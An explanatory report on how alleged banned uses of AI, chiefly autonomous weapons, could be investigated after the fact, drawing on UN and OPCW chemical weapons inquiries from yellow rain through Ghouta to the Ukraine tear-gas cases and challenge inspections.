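# Investigating alleged prohibited uses of AI: what chemical weapons investigations can teach

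## What counts as a prohibited use of AI, and why compare it with chemical weapons?

A use ban is a rule against using artificial intelligence for a stated purpose or in a stated way, whatever the system can do. A rule that no machine may pick out and kill people would be a use ban. Diplomats have discussed an international rule on such weapons for more than ten years without agreeing on one. The European Union already bans police from scanning the faces of everyone in a public square, with some exceptions.

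If states ever do agree to prohibit certain uses of AI, one will sooner or later accuse another of breaking the agreement, and the accused will probably deny it. After-the-fact verification means investigating a past event to check whether someone kept a rule. No international body has this task for AI, but the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have done it for chemical weapons for decades, sometimes over the objections of the suspected government. Their practice is the closest available example of how such investigations could work for AI.

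### Bans on use, capability and behaviour

A lawmaker could write a ban on mass surveillance in several ways. A use ban would forbid the deployment but not the technology. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the example of a system that is technically capable of watching a public space but may not be deployed to do so. A capability ban would forbid anyone to build or keep software that can follow a named person from camera to camera, even if it never runs. A behaviour ban would require developers to constrain what the system does. In the post's example, an AI agent must never track the neighbours' movements, even when its user tells it to, and the safeguard must survive "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round it.

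The choice decides who has to prove what, and when. Inspectors could check a capability ban by testing the system before anyone used it. For behaviour bans, the post wants developers to demonstrate before release that their systems will stay within the line, and concedes that the developers of many current language models probably cannot. Use bans work more like ordinary criminal law. World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by a group that includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, expects governments to enforce them mainly after the event, through penalties, as they do with other rules on human conduct. ("Red line" is the campaigners' term for an absolute prohibition.)

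These categories overlap. The World Economic Forum group lists "no breaking into computer systems" as a limit on AI behaviour, but the same intrusion would also break a use ban if a government ordered its hackers to use an AI agent against a neighbour's power grid. For an investigator, a use ban is different because it concerns a decision made by a person or a government, so evidence about orders, purposes and approvals matters as much as evidence about the machine.

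### The uses most often proposed for prohibition

Autonomous weapons have received the most diplomatic attention. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. With a remotely operated weapon, a human chooses the target and attacks it from a distance. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines", according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. They want a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and those that deliberately target people, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The treaty would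 restrict other autonomous weapons without banning them.

AI control of nuclear launch is a second candidate. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this was a political statement with no way to check compliance. Mass surveillance is also on most lists, and UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* calls for banning both it and social scoring, the rating of people by their conduct. Another candidate is cyberattacks that an AI system carries out largely by itself, such as against a hospital network or an electricity grid. Other proposals cover AI-generated child abuse material, the impersonation of real people, and running critical infrastructure without human oversight.

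Some of these uses are easier to investigate than others. A drone strike happens at a particular place and time and leaves wreckage. A cyberattack also has victims who know that something happened to them, though perhaps not whether a person or a program issued the commands. Surveillance may run for years without an event that anyone could report. The nuclear case fits the comparison with chemical attacks worst, because the breach would be handing the decision to an AI, long before any launch, and an inquiry that had to wait for a launch would be worthless. The comparison therefore works best for weapons, fairly well for cyberattacks, and poorly for the rest.

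### The law as of December 2026

No worldwide treaty bans any of these four uses. The most advanced effort is on autonomous weapons, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

The parties held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 November 2026 into the early hours of 21 November. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they gave an expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, and left open whether it will be binding. They did not agree to negotiate a treaty. The United States had argued for voluntary norms, and Russia held that international humanitarian law, the rules on the conduct of war, already governs autonomous weapons.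 Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a draft from about two in the morning that would have had states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold writes for Lex International, which favours a treaty, and some of the account rests on what delegates said in corridors, but the result matches the adopted text. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference's final document, notes that the word "negotiate" does not appear in the decision.

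According to that report, the expert group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and will recommend in 2028 whether the parties should adopt its text as a binding protocol. The group works by consensus, so the states that resisted a treaty in November can also resist the recommendation. There was some movement, since the group previously had to assemble "elements" of an instrument and must now write the instrument itself. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward, while ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

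States have a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system, which may be the most useful product of the process for investigators. In a report adopted on 4 September 2026, the expert group characterised such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by an operator. It excluded cases in which the people who plan or carry out an attack decide on the specific target and the timing. The same drone model could therefore meet the definition on one mission but not on the next, depending on what a human had decided beforehand. The group agreed nothing of substance on prohibitions, according to 日本時事新聞, which cites an ICRC working paper.

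Support for a rule is much wider in the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. A year earlier the committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a milder text that asked only for completion of the elements with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The full Assembly votes separately on the committee's texts, and its disarmament resolutions do not bind states. Some states have opposed even discussion. A broader 2025 resolution on military AI provided for three days of talks among member states in 2026. The United States, Russia, Israel, North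 Korea and Burundi voted against it, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024, but its delegation objected that the 2025 resolution risked leading towards global governance of the technology.

Outside the weapons talks, the most prominent initiative is the Global Call for AI Red Lines. More than 50 organisations and more than 200 public figures, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, launched it on 22 September 2025. They asked governments to reach a political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. Under the Geneva outcome, even a recommendation about binding rules on autonomous weapons would come two years after that date.

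The European Union has an enforceable ban on certain uses of AI. Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits practices including subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring and certain kinds of real-time face recognition in public. Each member state designates authorities to enforce the ban. They can demand documents, and a company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An international team investigating another government's conduct would not have these powers over that government. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it leaves out the military uses that an international weapons ban would cover.

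### Why the checking comes after the event

Article 5 also shows why nobody can verify a use ban by examining the equipment. It lets police, with authorisation, run real-time face recognition in a public place to look for an abducted child, but forbids them to use it to identify everyone who walks past. The cameras, software and officers may be the same in both cases. An inspector who took the system apart would learn that it can recognise faces, but whether the search was lawful depends on whom the police were looking for and who authorised it.

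The same difficulty is greater with weapons. A drone that can find and hit a moving target without its pilot may be used to shoot down other drones over an empty field, which most proposals would restrict but not prohibit. Its owner could use it to attack people a week later. Changing a weapon's settings may be enough to remove the need for human approval, which is one reason inspecting software in advance cannot confirm how a weapon will operate once deployed.

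A serious objection to relying on checks of this kind is that they come too late for the victims. The post on the OECD's site argues that punishment cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and it asks for proof of safety in advance for such dangers. That seems right for harms that can happen only once. But attacks with a forbidden weapon tend to recur, and a credible finding about one can help deter the next. Investigating afterwards still requires preparation. If the police in the example had kept no record of whom they were searching for, no inquiry could tell the two searches apart.

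### What an investigation has to answer

Suppose that small drones attack a market in a border town and kill thirty people. The town's government accuses its neighbour of using autonomous weapons, which both have promised not to do. That accusation bundles together four questions:

- Did the attack happen, at the place and time alleged?
- Did the attacker use the forbidden means, here a weapon that selected its own targets?
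- Who was responsible?
- Was the act unlawful?

Fact-finding establishes what happened and by what means, and investigators can do it without naming a culprit. Attribution establishes who was responsible. Whether the act was unlawful is a further legal judgement, which a different body may have to make.

The answers can differ. If pilots flew the drones into the market by remote control, knowing who was there, they committed a grave crime but did not break the ban on autonomous weapons. If the drones chose their own targets and hit only soldiers, the attack might have been lawful under the older rules of war but still have broken a ban on targeting people autonomously. Investigators have to establish whether software or a soldier picked the target only if there is a specific prohibition. In the Geneva disagreement, Russia's view is that existing law is sufficient. On that view, the distinction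 would hardly matter for its own sake, and an inquiry could go straight to whether the attack was indiscriminate.

Even if the drones operated autonomously, investigators would need to find the people who activated them and the state or armed group behind them. According to the expert group's September report, responsibility for using these weapons cannot pass to a machine.

### The chemical weapons comparison

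The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is a 1993 treaty, in force since 1997, that prohibits the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements it. OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of members' declared stockpiles, and they visit declared chemical plants and investigate allegations of use. The UN has a separate procedure for such allegations, the Secretary-General's Mechanism, which dates from 1987 and also covers biological weapons.

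The main reason to compare AI with chemical weapons is that chemical weapons investigators have worked through real disputes, and no body concerned with AI has comparable experience. They have gone into a war zone, collected samples and testimony, and published findings that the accused government and its allies rejected. They had to settle questions that any AI inquiry would also face, such as who may request an investigation, how to protect evidence from tampering, and how sure a team must be before it states a conclusion.

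The main weakness of the comparison is that a nerve agent is a substance, while a use of AI is a process. Sarin leaves breakdown products in soil and blood that a laboratory can find weeks later. No residue in a crater shows whether software or a soldier selected the target. Two drones of the same make, carrying the same explosive, can leave identical wreckage even if a pilot controlled only one of them.

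The contrast is a little less stark than it looks, because the CWC also works partly as a use ban. It treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Chlorine, for example, is used to purify drinking water, but chlorine attacks have killed people in Syria. The gas disperses quickly and leaves traces that can be hard to tell from ordinary chlorine compounds, so investigators there relied heavily on gas cylinders, the damage where the cylinders had landed, and what witnesses saw and smelled. A dispute over who or what chose a target would resemble those chlorine cases far more than a sarin case.

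## How is an alleged chemical attack investigated?

Investigators of an alleged chemical attack have to reach the site before the traces fade, collect samples that the accused cannot easily dismiss as planted, and compare the laboratory results with the accounts of survivors and doctors. The United Nations wrote its rules for this work in the late 1980s. A few years earlier, a team it sent to investigate a famous accusation never reached any of the places concerned and could not determine whether an attack had happened.

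### Yellow rain

From the mid-1970s, refugees from Laos said that aircraft had released a yellow substance over their villages and that people underneath had vomited, bled and died. Most of the refugees were Hmong, a highland people, many of whom had fought on the American side in the region's wars. In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, announced physical evidence of toxin weapons in Southeast Asia, and US officials blamed the Soviet Union and its allies. The evidence was a leaf and a stem from Cambodia, on which a university laboratory in Minnesota had measured high levels of trichothecenes, poisons that certain moulds produce. US officials argued that such amounts did not occur naturally in the region. In March 1982 Haig told Congress that chemical and toxin attacks had killed more than 10,000 people in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan.

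The UN General Assembly had already asked for an investigation. Esmat Ezz, a doctor and general in the Egyptian army, led the team. None of the three governments let it in, so it interviewed refugees in Thailand and Pakistan and examined samples that other people had collected. In late 1982 the team reported that it could not call the allegations proven, but could not disregard the circumstantial evidence that somebody had used a toxic chemical in some cases.

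The yellow spots turned out to be full of pollen. In 1983 Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, Thomas Seeley, a Yale bee specialist, and their colleagues argued that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which leave the nest in large numbers to defecate in flight. The pollen grains were hollow, as they are after a bee digests their contents. Meselson and Seeley were caught in a shower of such droppings in Thailand in 1984. Supporters of the toxin claim replied that bees could not explain the poison found on the leaf or in the blood and urine of people who reported attacks. US officials also suggested that the attackers had deliberately mixed pollen into the agent. But US Army and British chemists tested many more samples and could not reproduce the Minnesota results. Most scientists who have studied the spots now accept the bee explanation, though the US government has never withdrawn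 its accusation. The bee explanation does not rule out an attack on the Hmong with some other chemical.

Haig made his announcement before anyone knew how common mould toxins were in the region. To find out, the Americans would have needed control samples, meaning leaves picked in the same season from places with no alleged attack and tested in the same way. With access to the villages, the UN team could have collected leaves from both the alleged attack sites and the control sites, and looked for bomb fragments and graves. For its controls, an AI inquiry would need records of how the same drones or software behave when nobody alleges a violation.

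### The Secretary-General's Mechanism

UN teams fared better during the Iran-Iraq War. Iran invited them in, and from 1984 they confirmed that mustard gas and a nerve agent had been used against Iranians. The General Assembly gave these improvised missions a permanent basis on 30 November 1987, when it asked the Secretary-General in resolution 42/37 C to investigate reports of chemical or biological attacks, "ascertain the facts of the matter" and report promptly to all member states. The resulting procedure, the Secretary-General's Mechanism, predates the CWC by more than five years.

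Six experts from Bulgaria, Egypt, France, the Soviet Union, Sweden and the United States worked out the details, with Ezz again as chair. Their guidelines are in the UN's *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons* (1989). They worded every step as a recommendation, because a state could still refuse to admit a team.

Any UN member state may ask for an investigation, even if it was not attacked itself. Charities and groups of survivors cannot ask directly, but they may persuade a government to do so. As far as the state knows, the request should give the coordinates of the site, the weather, the type of weapon, how many people died or were injured, their symptoms, the effects on animals and plants, and what samples exist. A state reporting a prohibited use of AI would need to give the time, the place, the suspected system, and its reasons for thinking that software made the decision.

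The Secretary-General then judges whether the information is sufficient and credible, and can ask the accusing state to clarify it within 24 to 36 hours. The Secretary-General should decide whether to send a team within 24 hours of the report, and the team should leave within 48 hours of that decision, both "if possible". The Secretary-General may decide against sending a team because the report is too weak, too much time has passed, or the host does not guarantee safe access, but should explain why. If access is the problem, the team can look for evidence in a neighbouring country. Digital records can disappear faster than nerve agent because many systems overwrite their logs automatically. Someone investigating an alleged use of AI would therefore need the power to order armies and companies to stop deleting records on the day a request arrives.

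The Mechanism has no standing staff. Governments nominate experts and laboratories, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) keeps the lists (UNODA, *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*). Some experts advise the Secretary-General on the evidence and the choice of team, and others go into the field. Under the UN guidelines, laboratories should take part in trial analyses, so that the Secretary-General knows which can identify a known agent and which can notice an unfamiliar one. An AI roster would need drone engineers, specialists in recovering data from damaged chips, and people who can test models. Many of these people work for the companies or armies that an inquiry might concern.

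Before they leave, the experts plan which samples to take and whom to interview. UNODA suggests that they consider making one named person responsible for collecting, storing and transporting the samples. The host state should let the team move freely and interview anyone it needs to. In return, the host may send an observer and receive duplicates of the samples. In an AI investigation, the team would also need access to computers and to the people who configured them.

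The final report should state how far the team has substantiated the allegation. Any expert who disagrees can have their opinion recorded in it. A team investigating an alleged prohibited use of AI would need a way to publish its reasoning without publishing the design of a weapon.

Since 1997, the OPCW has been responsible for investigating alleged chemical attacks in countries that belong to the CWC. The UN Mechanism still covers countries outside the CWC, and it is the only international means of investigating an alleged biological attack. Governments have rarely used it. UNODA's *Past UNSGM Investigations* lists three cases under the current guidelines: Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992, and Syria in 2013.

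### Getting into Ghouta

In March 2013, Syria was not a party to the CWC, but its government was the first to ask for an inquiry. It alleged that rebels had fired a rocket containing a toxic chemical at Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo, on 19 March. On 21 March, France and Britain made their own request, which also named other places. The Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, set up a mission that day and soon appointed Åke Sellström, a Swedish scientist, to lead it.

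The team then had to wait, because Syria had asked about one incident and the UN insisted on considering every credible allegation. An advance party spent five weeks in Cyprus in case the two sides agreed, according to the mission's final report in the UN's *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013). Syria and the UN settled the terms only in mid-August. The inspectors reached Damascus on 18 August, 150 days after Ban had established the mission, although the guidelines had envisaged a departure within two days.

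In the early hours of 21 August, rockets hit Ghouta, an area of suburbs around Damascus where the opposition held territory. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to more than 1,400. The inspectors were already in Damascus but took five days to reach the first site. The government and opposition groups agreed to a ceasefire of five hours a day from 26 to 29 August. On the first day, a sniper fired on the convoy, and the team spent two hours in Moadamiyah. On 28 and 29 August, it spent a total of five and a half hours in Zamalka and Ein Tarma. Its conclusions about Ghouta therefore rest on seven and a half hours at the scene. An AI inquiry in a war would need the same kind of local ceasefires, and more time if its experts had to copy data from equipment they could not take away.

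With so little time, the inspectors depended on local people to prepare the visits. An opposition leader took charge of the inspectors' safety. Local doctors selected 80 survivors who had moderate or severe symptoms, or who could describe the attack clearly, and the inspectors chose 36 of them to examine. They interviewed 28 survivors in detail and 25 others briefly, along with nine nurses and seven doctors. Of the 36 patients, 78 per cent had lost consciousness and 61 per cent had struggled to breathe. Five to seven days after the attack, some still had constricted pupils, a typical sign of exposure to nerve agent.

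The doctors had deliberately picked the worst cases, which was a sensible way to find out which chemical people had breathed, but could not show how many people in Ghouta had breathed it. Survivors could also describe what the agent had done to their bodies, whereas someone who survives a drone attack can rarely tell whether software was choosing the targets. A team investigating an alleged use of AI would need to interview operators, commanders and engineers, most of whom would be on the accused side.

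### Samples, seals and laboratories

In Ghouta the inspectors collected 30 environmental samples, including soil, rocket fragments, a pillow, a head scarf and a rubber window gasket. They also took blood from 34 survivors, urine from 15 and hair from three. To be useful as evidence, each sample needed a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held it from collection to analysis.

The UN (2013) report on Ghouta describes how the team kept track of its samples. Inspectors filmed and witnessed the collection, then sealed and labelled each item. At least one inspector stayed with the samples until the team reached its office, and after that the samples were always either under tamper-proof seal or in an inspector's hands. Each transfer produced a receipt. On 31 August the team handed the samples to OPCW laboratory staff at Rotterdam airport while Syrian representatives watched, which made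 it harder for the Syrian government to claim later that somebody had switched them on the way.

The OPCW laboratory checked the seals, divided the samples and sent matching portions to designated laboratories, independent ones that have passed the OPCW's proficiency tests. The UN guidelines recommend two laboratories for the immediate analysis and a third in case their results conflict. They also recommend mixing in control samples that the laboratories cannot tell from the real ones. For Ghouta, the controls included unused wipes, clean solvent, and soil to which the OPCW had added a known compound. Both laboratories found the added compound and reported nothing in the wipes and solvent. Two other laboratories tested the blood.

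| Samples | Positive at one laboratory | Positive at the other |
|---|---|---|
| Moadamiyah: 13 environmental samples, tested for sarin | 0 | 0 |
| Zamalka and Ein Tarma: 17 environmental samples, tested for sarin | 10 | 17 |
| Moadamiyah: 15 blood samples, tested for signs of sarin exposure | 14 | 15 |
| Zamalka: 19 blood samples, tested for signs of sarin exposure | 15 | 16 |

The laboratory results were less uniform than public statements at the time suggested. In seven samples from Zamalka and Ein Tarma, only one of the two laboratories found intact sarin. The other found sarin's breakdown products or by-products in all seven, so the two probably differed in sensitivity. Neither laboratory found intact sarin in the soil and wipe samples from Moadamiyah, and they agreed on related chemicals in only one sample, of soil. Those samples alone would have made a weak case, so the case for sarin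 in Moadamiyah depends mainly on the blood results, which were almost unanimous, and on the symptoms. Laboratory results that arrived after the September report supported its conclusions.

The same team was much stricter about samples that other people had collected. Russia gave it a report in which Russian investigators had found sarin at Khan al-Asal, and France gave it one with positive samples from Saraqueb, a town in the north. The team declined to rely on either report because it could not verify the chain of custody. It treated evidence from a woman who had died after the Saraqueb attack differently, because its members had watched her autopsy in Turkey. Most of the organs tested showed signs of sarin. By December the mission had received 16 allegations, pursued seven and concluded that chemical weapons had been used in five of those cases, including Ghouta.

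Investigators can copy a digital file perfectly, unlike a chemical sample, and send it to several laboratories, but a forger can also alter it without leaving a physical trace. An AI inquiry would need to record a hash of each file on collection. A hash is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. The inquiry would also need at least two laboratories that can run the recovered software independently.

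### What the inspectors found out, and what they left to others

The rocket remains connected the chemical to an attack. In Moadamiyah, the inspectors found the motor of a 140 mm artillery rocket without its warhead. In the eastern suburbs, they found parts of a larger rocket, 330 mm across, whose warhead could hold about 56 litres of liquid. The inspectors were worried about the condition of the sites because other people had walked over the debris and moved some of it, and men arrived during the visits carrying more suspected munitions.

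The inspectors could work out a flight path at only two of the five impact sites. At one, they drew a line between the crater and a hole the rocket had torn in a screen of plants on top of a wall. At the other, the body of the rocket was still stuck in soft earth, pointing back the way it had come. The first rocket had arrived from the north-east and the second from the west-north-west.

On 16 September Ban published the team's conclusion that there was "clear and convincing evidence" that rockets containing sarin had struck all three places. The team did not name the attacker because its mandate was to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons. Within hours, Britain, France and the United States said the report left no doubt that the Syrian government was responsible, according to RFE/RL. The Moscow Times (2013) reported that Human Rights Watch had traced the rockets' flight paths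 back to a base of Syria's Republican Guard.

Richard Lloyd and Theodore Postol, two American weapons specialists, found a flaw in that last argument a few months later. They estimated that the larger rocket could fly only about two kilometres, and the base was more than nine kilometres away. This undermined the simplest argument against the Syrian government, but it did not clear the government. An AI inquiry with a similar mandate would need the weapon's software or records as well as its wreckage.

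### The OPCW Fact-Finding Mission in Syria

Syria joined the CWC in September 2013, and the OPCW became responsible for investigating new allegations there. In spring 2014, reports emerged of chlorine attacks on villages in the north. That April, the OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, created the Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons. Like Sellström's team, it was not asked to identify who had used them. In late May, a roadside bomb and gunfire hit the mission's convoy on the way to one of the villages, and the team abandoned the visit.

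The team instead interviewed more than thirty victims, doctors and other witnesses outside Syria, and studied videos and medical records. In September 2014 it concluded with high confidence that somebody had used chlorine "systematically and repeatedly" in three villages. It had no soil samples of its own, so the finding depended on how well separate accounts matched. People who had been in different places described similar sounds, smells and injuries. But witnesses can influence one another, and a hostile government can reject their testimony more easily than a laboratory result.

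After a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission again did not reach the site. Its members attended autopsies in Turkey and took blood from survivors. Opponents of the government gave them soil and other items from the town, and the government later did the same. Both sets contained sarin, though the team had not controlled the custody of either. The Syrian government had little reason to plant sarin in its own samples, so the agreement between two hostile sources partly made up for the missing custody records. In an AI case, investigators could look for similar agreement between, for example, a captured drone's memory and the victims' recordings of its radio signals, provided both sides had kept their data.

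The OPCW Fact-Finding Mission collected samples in the town of Douma in 2018, and former OPCW inspectors later disputed its findings. The Joint Investigative Mechanism, and then the Investigation and Identification Team, investigated who was responsible for attacks in Syria. All of this work drew on a permanent organisation with inspectors, a budget and a laboratory, which the 1987 Mechanism lacks. Creating an equivalent for AI would need a treaty, or at least a group of states willing to pay for the staff between crises.

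### The assistance visits to Ukraine

Ukraine has used a more modest procedure since 2024. Article VIII of the CWC lets any member ask the OPCW's staff for technical assistance, including the evaluation of chemicals. Ukraine has made such requests about grenades containing CS, a tear gas that police may use against rioters but that the CWC forbids as a method of warfare.

The first case began on 20 September 2024 in a trench near the village of Illinka. Ukrainian border guards heard a drone and then something hitting the ground. One of them found a silver grenade canister, noticed a sharp smell and left with streaming eyes. Two days later, Ukrainian investigators filmed themselves collecting the grenade, soil from a dark stain beside it, and a control sample of soil from about ten metres away. The OPCW team received these samples from the Ukrainian authorities, checked the seals and compared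 the videos with the paperwork. It also interviewed four people with only an interpreter present, and filmed the messages on witnesses' phones to confirm when they had reported the object. OPCW (2024) concluded that Ukraine had maintained the chain of custody.

Two laboratories found CS in the grenade and the stained soil. One of them also found a trace in the control sample, which was taken ten metres away, too close for a clean comparison. CS may have drifted along the trench, or the collectors may have carried it on their gloves.

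In 2013 Sellström's team refused to rely on samples from France and Russia. The OPCW could accept Ukraine's because the Ukrainians had sealed the items on the spot and filmed the work, and because the OPCW could question the people involved within two months. A government that expects to make accusations can therefore do much in advance to make its evidence usable. For AI, states would need to agree, before anyone makes an accusation, on how to seal a captured drone's memory or a server's logs.

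A second report, from February 2025, concerned three incidents in October 2024. It confirmed the chain of custody for nine samples and the presence of CS (OPCW, 2025). The third case is closer to what an inquiry into autonomous weapons might face. On 28 February 2025, a border guard near the village of Mariivka intercepted the video feed of an approaching drone and recognised the power lines on it. His commander shot the drone down about 30 metres away, and soldiers found two grenades with the wreckage. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), laboratories found CS in the grenades and a very low level of it on the drone's frame.

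The OPCW relied heavily on metadata in these cases, meaning the time, place and device that a phone or camera stores with each recording. In 2024 it wrote that metadata establish these facts "with certainty". The June 2025 report omits that phrase, which is an improvement because people can edit metadata. The team's stronger evidence was that the files, the phone messages and the witnesses agreed. An AI inquiry would need the same cross-checks, since its main evidence might be only files.

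In an assistance visit, the OPCW evaluates what the requesting state hands over. The visit may not establish who carried out the attack, and the published reports refer only to "opposing troops". The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* notes that the second report did not identify who had used the CS. A CWC member would have to make a specific and substantiated request before the OPCW could open a formal investigation of alleged use, according to Arms Control Today.

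Russia objects that the OPCW has already exceeded its powers. TASS, a Russian state news agency, quoted Russian diplomats as saying that technical assistance covers only an assessment, not witness interviews or other investigative work. This objection does not explain the CS in the grenades. A more serious weakness is that the requesting state chooses the cases. Ukraine (2026) told the OPCW's Executive Council that it had recorded more than 12,500 incidents with hazardous chemical munitions. The three published reports cover five incidents, so they are good evidence about those five but little evidence of how often such attacks occur.

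In November 2026 Ukraine called on the OPCW to move from documenting attacks to identifying those responsible, according to Ukrinform's *Україна закликала ОЗХЗ встановити відповідальних за застосування Росією хімічних речовин на фронті*. That month, at Ukraine's request, the OPCW published a Ukrainian national investigation that blames Russian troops for the Illinka incident. *Ukraine’s own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the OPCW judged Ukraine's handling of the evidence to have met its standards. That judgement concerns custody of the evidence, not who dropped the grenade. Russia's envoy said the 79-page report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel, while 35 countries and the European Union welcomed the report.

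Russia has also asked the OPCW for an assistance visit under the same article to examine its own allegations against Ukraine, according to *莫斯科正在與禁化武組織積極開展合作以調查烏方使用有毒物質的情況* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik. Fenin (2026) reports in *Следствие везли* that Russia expects the experts in 2027.

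## Could inspectors demand access at short notice?

Sellström's team waited 150 days to get to Damascus, and the OPCW's experts went to Ukraine because Ukraine had asked for them. The CWC also provides a much stronger power, the challenge inspection. One member names a site in another member's territory, and the OPCW sends inspectors there within days, even if the host objects. No member is known to have used this power in almost thirty years. An AI inquiry would need it more than a chemical one does, because the accused usually holds the records that show whether software or a soldier picked a target.

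### The rules

Under Article IX of the CWC and Part X of its Verification Annex, any member may request an inspection of "any facility or location" under another member's control, including one that the other has never declared. The US government's Chemical Weapons Convention website publishes these rules as *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* and *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. Only governments can request these inspections. The OPCW's staff cannot start any investigation themselves, as the Director-General reminded members in an *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

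The requesting state must say which rule it thinks the host has broken and what information raised the concern. It has to name the country at once, but can hold back the exact location until the OPCW needs to notify the host.

The request goes to the OPCW's Director-General and to its Executive Council of 41 member states. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Stopping the inspection takes three quarters of all the Council's members, or 31 votes, so abstentions and absences help it go ahead. In the CCW, a single state can block a decision. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports that 28 experts from eight countries, meeting at a workshop, thought a blocking vote extremely unlikely.

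The treaty counts most of its deadlines from the moment the team reaches the point of entry, usually an airport. These are the limits for a site that the host has not declared:

| Hours before or after the team's arrival | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 before | The OPCW tells the host which site the inspectors want to see |
| 0 | The team arrives and presents its mandate |
| By 12 after | The host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
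| By 24 after | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| By 36 after | The host brings the team to the perimeter, where it begins to watch the exits |
| By 108 after | The inspectors go in |
| 84 hours after entry | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

A host that gets the minimum 12 hours' notice can take up to five days after learning the location to let inspectors in. It may have even longer if news of the request leaks from the Council, as Tucker's workshop expected. Declared chemical plants must let inspectors in much sooner, within 39 hours on the same notice. That total includes the 12 hours' notice, up to 24 hours for the team to reach the perimeter, and up to three hours for the briefing before entry.

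Much of the waiting time is for negotiating the perimeter, the line around the area that the inspectors may search. The host can propose a different line, but it must enclose the whole requested area. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the host's line stands. Tucker's workshop noted that enlarging the area gives the host more places to hide things.

Once inside, the inspectors negotiate with the host over what they may see, under rules called managed access. Part X lets the host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by taking papers out of offices, covering equipment, logging off computers, or asking the inspectors to choose a few buildings at random. In exceptional cases, it may admit only one inspector to part of the site. In return, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to chemical weapons, for example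 by lifting part of the cover. John Walker of the British Foreign Office told the workshop that in British trial inspections, no building had been too sensitive for some form of access.

Workshop participants also played through an inspection in an invented country. Officials let the inspectors into five of a laboratory's fifteen rooms, chosen at random by number, and all five were empty. On the way out, the team leader noticed a high-security area and asked to see it. The officials refused because the draw had not included it.

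After the inspection, the Executive Council considers whether the host broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right. The only specific penalty for abuse in Article IX is that the Council must examine whether the accuser should pay some of the inspection's cost.

If the complaint is about an attack, the inspectors follow a different part of the annex, *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*. If a team isn't sent within 24 hours, the Director-General must explain why. The team does much the same work as one under the UN's guidelines, but it has a right to enter affected areas, hospitals and refugee camps. It may also visit "other locations it deems relevant", which might include an army headquarters, but it has to consult the host country and no deadline applies. These rules would suit the scene of a drone attack, but the timetable in Part X is the better model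 for a computer room in the attacker's own country.

### Why nobody has asked for one

As of July 2025, no member had requested a challenge inspection or a formal investigation of alleged use since the treaty took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No request has become public since then.

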